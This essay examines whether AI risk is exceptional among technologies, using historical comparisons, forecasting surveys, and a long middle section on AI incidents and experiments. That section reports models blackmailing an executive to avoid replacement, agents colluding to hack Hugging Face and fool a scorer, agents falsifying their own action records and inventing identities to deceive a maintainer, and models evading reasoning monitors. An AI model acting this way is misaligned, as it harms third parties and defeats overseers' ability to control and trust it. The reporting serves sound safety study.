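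In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares use the treaties as a precedent, observing that governments have already banned chemical weapons and limited nuclear ones without becoming totalitarian. They think governments could control the most advanced AI without intruding much more on ordinary life than they do to control nuclear weapons, because building it currently takes a vast number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They concede that this might change if chips and methods keep improving. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build a superintelligence on widely available hardware.

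The treaties also required less than a ban on superintelligence would. They let the great powers keep their bombs, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence, governments included. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability in the same way. And the world has survived some failures of the treaties, such as North Korea's bomb test in 2006. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it might not survive one country's breach of a ban on superintelligence.

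Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race to build superintelligent AI. A country might lose the race, or the race might start a war, and both dangers are familiar from the Cold War. The new danger is that the winner might lose control of the AI. Nuclear deterrence works, to the extent that it does, because bombs don't act on their own and the people who control them want to live.

### Which cases to compare

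| Case | Who raised the alarm | Could people reverse the harm? | Could it act by itself? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1920s | Public health experts | Only partly, over decades | No | Makers resumed sales; the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
| Radio dramas, 1930s and 1940s | Doctors, parents and newspapers | Probably | No | The worry faded |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Physicists, including some who had worked on the bomb | Not after a large war | No | No use in war since 1945; nine countries have them |
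| Gene splicing, 1974 | Scientists in the field | Not if a dangerous germ had spread | It could multiply | A short pause, then rules that officials later relaxed |
| Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, 2000 | Bill Joy | Not if self-copying machines or germs escaped | Some products could multiply, and robots might plan | Work continued |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Two private citizens | No | It would have spread, but not planned | Safe operation |
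| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists, including some who had hoped to make them | Probably not | They could multiply and evolve | Researchers apparently stopped; no government policy by July 2026 |
| Superintelligence | AI researchers, some company heads and campaigners | Not if it took control | It could plan, and perhaps copy and improve itself | Undecided |

Radio, television and novels all caused alarm but no catastrophe, so someone who compares AI with them will reasonably expect another false alarm. There is far less evidence about inventions that could multiply or act by themselves. Gene splicing turned out well, but nobody has built a mirror bacterium, a self-copying nanomachine or a superintelligence, and one result is not enough to estimate how often such inventions go wrong.

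A useful comparison shares the features that make the claimed danger possible, so the best one depends on the claim. The panic over radio is a fair guide to the claim that chatbots are ruining children's minds, and people should be suspicious of that claim. But radio is a poor guide to the claim that a machine could take control from humanity, because no radio could have done so, however badly its makers designed it.

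Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, so they compare it with electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to pursue goals of its own, so they look for cases in which a single failure could be final. Because each side chose its comparison based on what it already believed about AI, the comparison isn't independent evidence for that belief.

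## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

The behaviour of AI systems can test those beliefs better than any comparison with radio or electricity. If AI is like other technology, it should fail in the same ways, by breaking down or by doing harm when people use it badly. By late 2026 researchers and companies had reported another kind of failure, in which AI agents deceived people and broke into computers to finish a job, although nobody had told them to. None of these systems is superintelligent, and most of the reports come from tests.

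### Blackmail in an invented office

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, by giving them access to the email of fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models resorted to blackmail even when nobody threatened to replace them, because the company's plans conflicted with the goal Anthropic had assigned. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it.

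Anthropic had written the story so that blackmail was the obvious way out and gentler methods would fail. The results therefore show what models can do in such a situation, but they are little evidence of how often models would do it in a real office. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test.

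A year later, agents attacked real companies. This made it harder to argue that a language model had merely produced a story like the many thrillers in its training data, which had been a reasonable objection to the earlier result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym that has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, cut off from the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

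Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours, they could work out the hidden strings without doing the hacking. But they had also read about ExploitGym online and concluded that its automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained that way.

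Hundreds of agents then worked on fooling the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked. They ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

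All this was pointless even as a way to cheat. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent found its answer. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right string, and their scores did not improve.

METR read the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, and found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Before that, it had seemed possible that they did not know they were doing anything wrong, and a Hugging Face employee had told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents joined because they expected the results to be useful and because they tended to help other agents. One stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated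 as authorisation. A few refused altogether, and some tried to stop the others from taking private data.

Only a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched ever used the message board, so a random sample of runs would have shown mostly ordinary work. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. An average over all runs would have made the danger look small, because the danger came from a rare situation in which nearly every agent behaved badly.

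METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it studied, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. These were small trials that were easy to spot. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents were trying to trick the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is mildly reassuring, although a false record still misleads people who read it.

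The investigators had six days and could not question the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. They had far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had done roughly 5 per cent of the activity they were investigating.

### Three companies and an open-source project

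OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that everything was a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

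The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was fake. Fifteen real systems ran the software in the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real.

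Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But Anthropic did not say how many of the runs had a faulty connection, so this figure does not show how often Claude attacked a real target when it had the chance. The two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar surprise on 28 July. It was running a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. The developers' filters against hacking were switched off, and the models were deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

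In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

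By these numbers, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol in one of its 35. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run made others more likely.

AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive strangers, because it did not think models with alignment training needed the instruction.

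### The same attack in a simulation

In September AISI reported testing whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would do the same thing in a simulated world where it could hurt nobody. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's filters were off again. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the testers had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and that Astra used invented identities to deceive the simulated reviewer into approving its code.

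AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra attacked outside targets less often, but still did so occasionally. It often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking was an improvement, but a cautious employee would not have taken an automatic reply as consent.

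OpenAI's own tests gave nearly the opposite ranking. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can learn to respect limits in one kind of exercise and still ignore them in another. It is therefore hard to call a model "better behaved" without naming the test.

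AISI says the main limitation of its result is that Astra may have noticed that the world was simulated. If it did, the rate could be too high or too low, because a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it thought Anthropic was testing it, but Mythos 5 published its malicious software because it had decided that nothing was real.

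### Training the behaviour out

If developers could reliably train such behaviour away, it would be an ordinary engineering problem. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an attempt to do this with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They trained the models to consider a short set of rules against covert actions before doing anything. A covert action hides or distorts something that the user or developer would want to know. Examples include lying about a mistake and secretly doing badly on a test on purpose. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

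But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. When the researchers raised this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they lowered it, the models took more. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had AI agents do the repairs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and flattery of the user. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and started again.

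For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(*score* − *baseline*)/(1 − *baseline*)

where *baseline* is the model's result before training and 1 is a perfect result. A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, in which a zero on any one test makes the total zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving one test and neglecting the rest.

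The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. People proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

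This is good news for hopes that safety research can keep up with AI. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deception is an engineering problem, at least for faults that people have already described and can measure. Most of the models were tiny by current standards, but longer experiments on two much larger ones also succeeded.

The automated researchers also had the fault they were supposed to be fixing. A monitor caught them cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used test data. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs, but any cheating the monitor missed would have remained in the results.

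*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which automated research contains mistakes that neither the agents nor the people checking their work notice. Everyone would then be confident that the next system was safe when it was not. This is much less likely where a test can show whether a method worked than for questions such as whether a system more capable than its examiners is telling them the truth.

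### What the companies stopped

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and AISI shut down its exercise within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI went further by locking away the model that had led the attack on Hugging Face and pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. When OpenAI published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It described the cost and delay to its research as significant.

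In September OpenAI also suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico attributes the suspension to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. By 1 December AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies can evidently stop work when a model alarms them, but OpenAI was testing the next version of Astra soon after suspending this one.

Incidents continued after July. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" that took some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. Engadget raises the possibility that rogue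 AI is behind recent hacks of this kind, but gives no evidence that it was behind this one, which may have been carried out by criminals using AI.

### Badly run tests

Many people in computer security saw nothing mysterious in these events. Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" because the testers had told agents to hack, connected them to the internet and removed the filters that normally stop them. Anthropic considers its three breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on OpenAI's weak monitoring and governance.

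OpenAI's figures support this reading. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, models in some cases attacked the infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI already had a program that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. It says the version it was running by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, although by then the company had studied the attack and knew what to look for. The remedies that followed were ordinary: better isolation, live monitoring and clear rules about who can stop a run.

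Even the missed warnings are typical of industrial accidents such as railway crashes and refinery fires. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a server failure on 5 July did not understand the significance of what that team had seen.

### A new kind of hazard

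The repair of that server is also the best evidence for the opposite reading. Rebuilding it wiped out the agents' first message board, although OpenAI did not yet know how much the board mattered. On 8 July, agents in a new round of tests created another board by a different method. They were not defending the old one, which was gone before they started, but the same model faced the same obstacle and found another way around it. This differs from a repaired valve failing again, because steam does not search for a different way out.

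For this reason, some researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers, the second of which makers of lathes and vaccines have never had to consider.

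In nearly every case, the agent was pursuing the task people had given it and chose only the means itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the spirit in stories that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The attack on Hugging Face went a little further. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, which is a mild form of instrumental convergence.

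The two readings are compatible. Open connections and missing monitors explain how the agents could reach real companies, but not why an agent that reached a real person invented false identities to deceive him. A chemical that leaks from a careless laboratory doesn't try to deceive anyone. On this evidence, AI agents already fail in a fundamentally different way from earlier inventions, though the harm they have done so far is well within what ordinary criminals do every week.

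### From these systems to stronger ones

People who fear superintelligence also need to know whether the failures of present systems are evidence about a system that could defeat everyone.

These experiments and incidents do show that real AI systems have deceived people to reach a goal, although nobody built them to deceive. The usual training methods produced this behavior by accident and could do so again in a more capable system.

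A rate such as 29.2 per cent applies only to one model, one set of instructions and one simulated world, so it does not establish how often the behaviour would happen elsewhere. A rate of zero does not show that a model is safe either. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, a tester who ran 300 trials would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. That calculation accounts only for chance, and assumes that the trials match the situations in which the model is used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes more broadly that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

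The number of runs also matters. If safeguards cut AISI's figure for Astra by a factor of a hundred, to 0.292 per cent, the chance of at least one attack in a thousand runs would still be about 95 per cent. Companies start far more than a thousand agents, although most such attacks would fail or do little damage. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but in July the agents found one another and about 700 went wrong together, which is more dangerous than 700 separate failures spread over a year.

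Comparisons between older and newer models would be the most useful evidence, but their results conflict. Only the latest of the three Anthropic models stopped, and Anthropic rightly cautions against concluding much from three cases. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than Sol, while AISI found that Astra behaved worse. Nobody can yet say whether more capable models are more or less likely to break the rules.

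There is no such doubt about their ability to do so. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed. The testers had asked for the attack, so it was not misbehaviour. The network also lacked human defenders, and a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, a system that breaks the rules as rarely as Sol but hacks as well as Astra would be more dangerous than Sol, because the maintainer who turned away AISI's agent in July might not notice an attempt by such a system.

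More capable systems could also make the evidence less reliable. Investigators learned what the agents were doing mainly by reading their reasoning. OpenAI tested whether Astra-class models could evade this kind of monitoring when told to, and found that they could, though apparently only on tasks that needed little reasoning. A system that could recognise every test and hide its reasoning might produce a perfect record whatever its goals were, so its good results would be weaker evidence than the same results from Sol.

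None of this shows that a superintelligence would be hostile. Faults such as cheating on impossible tasks may disappear as developers learn to reward agents for giving up, which OpenAI has started to do. The models of 2026 are in some ways ideal for research, because they are capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying but too weak to get away with it for long. Sam Marks hopes that studying each generation will teach people to handle it before the next arrives. But the intervals between models are short. AISI reported on Sol's misconduct in August, Astra's in September and the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra in early December.

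The people best placed to predict the next generation of models have not done it well. AISI, which designed Zero Energy and had tested earlier models, wrongly expected that no model released in 2026 would break in. The faulty router may account for part of this mistake. But AISI was trying to predict one measurable skill less than a year ahead, and predicting the goals of a superintelligence from the behaviour of present models is much harder.

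## What forecasters, researchers and the public think

Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the danger of superintelligence, which nobody can yet measure. The answers show who believes what, and whether people who compare AI with other dangers treat it as an exception. They don't establish how large the danger is, because there are no past superintelligences to check them against.

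### AI beside nuclear war and engineered germs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the largest attempt to have people estimate several dangers side by side. The institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who have been unusually good at predicting events up to about two years ahead. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them.

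Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, compares them with the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord's figures are his own judgement, meant to give only the right order of magnitude. They cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. The tournament's figures are medians, and it counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

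| Danger | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | too few answers | 3.3% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | about 17% |

The institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey because its funders feared that discussing them in the tournament might spread dangerous ideas. Only seven specialists in biological risk completed that survey after the tournament, so their median would be unreliable.

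Superforecasters and Ord both rank AI as the greatest danger, and experts rank it well above nuclear war. But Ord and the superforecasters differ widely on how much more dangerous it is than other threats. By Ord's estimates, AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. By the superforecasters' estimates, it is about five times as dangerous as nuclear war and 38 times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

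The ranking changes if the question is about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of doing this by 2100 and AI about 2 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests the ranking changes because people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could deliberately hunt for survivors. For superforecasters, then, AI was exceptional because it might leave nobody alive, which is fairly close to the argument Yudkowsky and Soares make from scope, though the superforecasters put the odds far lower.

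Hadshar also reports that when both groups were asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000 and the working time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share of each. But by the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. They apparently thought AI was more neglected, but that nuclear risk needed more money overall.

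Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and germs, so part of the worry about AI may reflect general pessimism. But pessimism would raise all of a person's estimates, so it doesn't explain why those for AI were highest.

### Estimates from 2026

The tournament's forecasts are dated, because participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed in May and June 2026.

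The panel considered a slow-progress scenario for 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15 per cent.

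The institute also worked out what share of all catastrophic risk each person attributed to AI. The median among experts was about 30 per cent if progress is slow and about two-thirds if it is rapid. At least half of the experts therefore rank AI above every other danger, including nuclear war and pandemics, in the rapid scenario. The survey has no separate figures for the other dangers, so it is unclear whether AI also ranks first in the slow scenario.

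Like Tegmark and Miotti, these experts treat extremely capable AI as an exception, much more than AI in general. Their rapid scenario falls slightly short of superintelligence because it includes systems that only match the best humans.

The share of risk attributed to AI depends partly on how forecasters classify deaths. If an AI system's mistake started a nuclear war, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear weapons. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so widely involved that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. Others treated war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress adds to the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

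Half of the experts also think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that America, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An expert could make this forecast and still think the restriction foolish.

### Asking AI researchers

In 1972, long before there was a campaign against superintelligent AI, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. About half of those who answered his question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

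Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recall Michie's poll and report a larger one from 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that a machine would someday do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and then to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave existential catastrophe 18 per cent.

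That average hides a large difference between the groups they invited.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |

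About two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, recruited at events Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who attend a conference on general AI presumably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues do. If the most-cited researchers had replied at the same rate, the overall average would probably have been lower. But even 8 per cent is an extraordinary figure for researchers to give for their own field.

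Later surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, reached many more people. In late 2023 it received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Respondents asked about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median answer of 10 per cent.

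The second question describes a narrower event, since people could also die because someone misused AI they controlled. It can't be more likely than the broader event, so consistent answers would have been lower. Mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster easier to picture.

Wording had an even greater effect on dates. AI Impacts described the milestone to researchers in two nearly identical ways and got answers 69 years apart. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they put the even chance at 2116.

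These surveys show that many people who build AI take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. They can't show whether those people consider AI more dangerous than other inventions, because none of them included questions asking researchers to rate nuclear war or pathogens.

### What the numbers are made of

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about first critical tries, shows openly how someone can arrive at an estimate. In a 2021 report he divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. Developers become able to build powerful planning systems at a reasonable cost (65 per cent), and they have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent). Systems that don't seek power turn out to be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent). Some systems then seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 per cent), they permanently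 disempower nearly everyone (40 per cent), and this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). Multiplied together, these come to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. Suppose a reader thinks each of the first five figures is ten percentage points too low. The result rises to 12 per cent. If each is ten points too high, it falls to just under 2 per cent. Hardly anyone could defend 65 per cent against 55 or 75 for such a step, so a sixfold range is well within what reasonable people could believe using the same argument. Carlsmith himself later raised the total to more than 10 per cent.

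Estimates vary far more from person to person. Those Hadshar collected range from James Fodor's 0.0005 per cent to Ord's 10 per cent, a factor of 20,000, although their definitions differ somewhat.

Estimates also depend on the form of the answer. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave figures about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A reader of the institute's announcement wondered whether the experts' 3 per cent was partly due to being asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be very large.

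Selection also affected the tournament. According to the comments under the announcement, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts who began the tournament dropped out, and the 3 per cent median comes from only 29 AI experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's predictions on 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

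This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI, at least where those figures depend on slow progress. But both groups expected too much of green technology. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

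The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose view of extinction to trust.

Participants who best predicted what the others would forecast had lower estimates of extinction. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of experts. This may be a sign of good judgement, but predicting what people you know will say is a different skill from predicting whether AI will cause extinction. Superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting one another, and they are a small community who have talked about forecasting for years.

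*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants discussed their disagreement for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. Anyone who adopts the average of such estimates is averaging over an unresolved disagreement. The estimates are still useful for policy because they show how uncertain informed people are, and very few are as low as Compton's three in a million.

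### Why pessimists are pessimistic

If people who fear AI were mostly against technology, their reasons would probably apply to other inventions too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) makes it possible to check this. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which interviews scientists, entrepreneurs and others. The models split each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and then grouped arguments that relied on the same chain of cause and effect.

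On existential risk, they found 32 kinds of pessimistic argument, which guests used 115 times in all. The most common, used 14 times, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace or destroy humanity. Guests also argued that self-improving AI would escape control (10 times), that AI would advance faster than safety research (9), and that a few organisations or governments would use it to dominate everyone else (7).

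Only one of the common arguments concerned technology in general. Guests argued 11 times that human knowledge of AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology was growing faster than the wisdom to use it, a worry much like Nielsen's and Bill Joy's. A few rarer arguments extend beyond AI, such as one about the fragility of all complex systems. Counting these generously brings the total to about 15 out of 115, or 13 per cent. The rest are about AI itself or what people would do with it.

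One proposal was to halt AI development and use biological enhancement to produce safer, presumably wiser, humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also support both measures, and their support for enhancement distinguishes their position from a Luddite opposition to technology.

Koçak and colleagues then compared each pessimistic argument with the optimistic ones and looked for the underlying disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. About 40 per cent of these were about causes, 26 per cent were forecasts and only 11 per cent were about values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will become powerful gradually and whether good AI systems could repair the damage done by bad ones. LeCun also thinks that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy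 thinks this record is irrelevant to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent two months examining why they disagreed. Koçak and colleagues note that this project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes, and that the two sides hardly converged.

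This is good evidence that fear of superintelligence is not just a general dislike of technology. But guests on one technology podcast are not a representative sample of experts, let alone of everyone who wants a ban, and people who distrust all machines are probably less likely to be invited. The study also covers the reasons people give, which may not be the reasons they hold. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and found nothing invented, but language models did most of the grouping into kinds of argument.

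### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans with the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. According to Hardin, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Of those polled, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent were content with unregulated development.

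The poll doesn't support Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and 5 per cent liked things as they were, at least 22 per cent chose neither, and some of them may have had no opinion. The 64 per cent is a fairer measure of support for the Statement's position.

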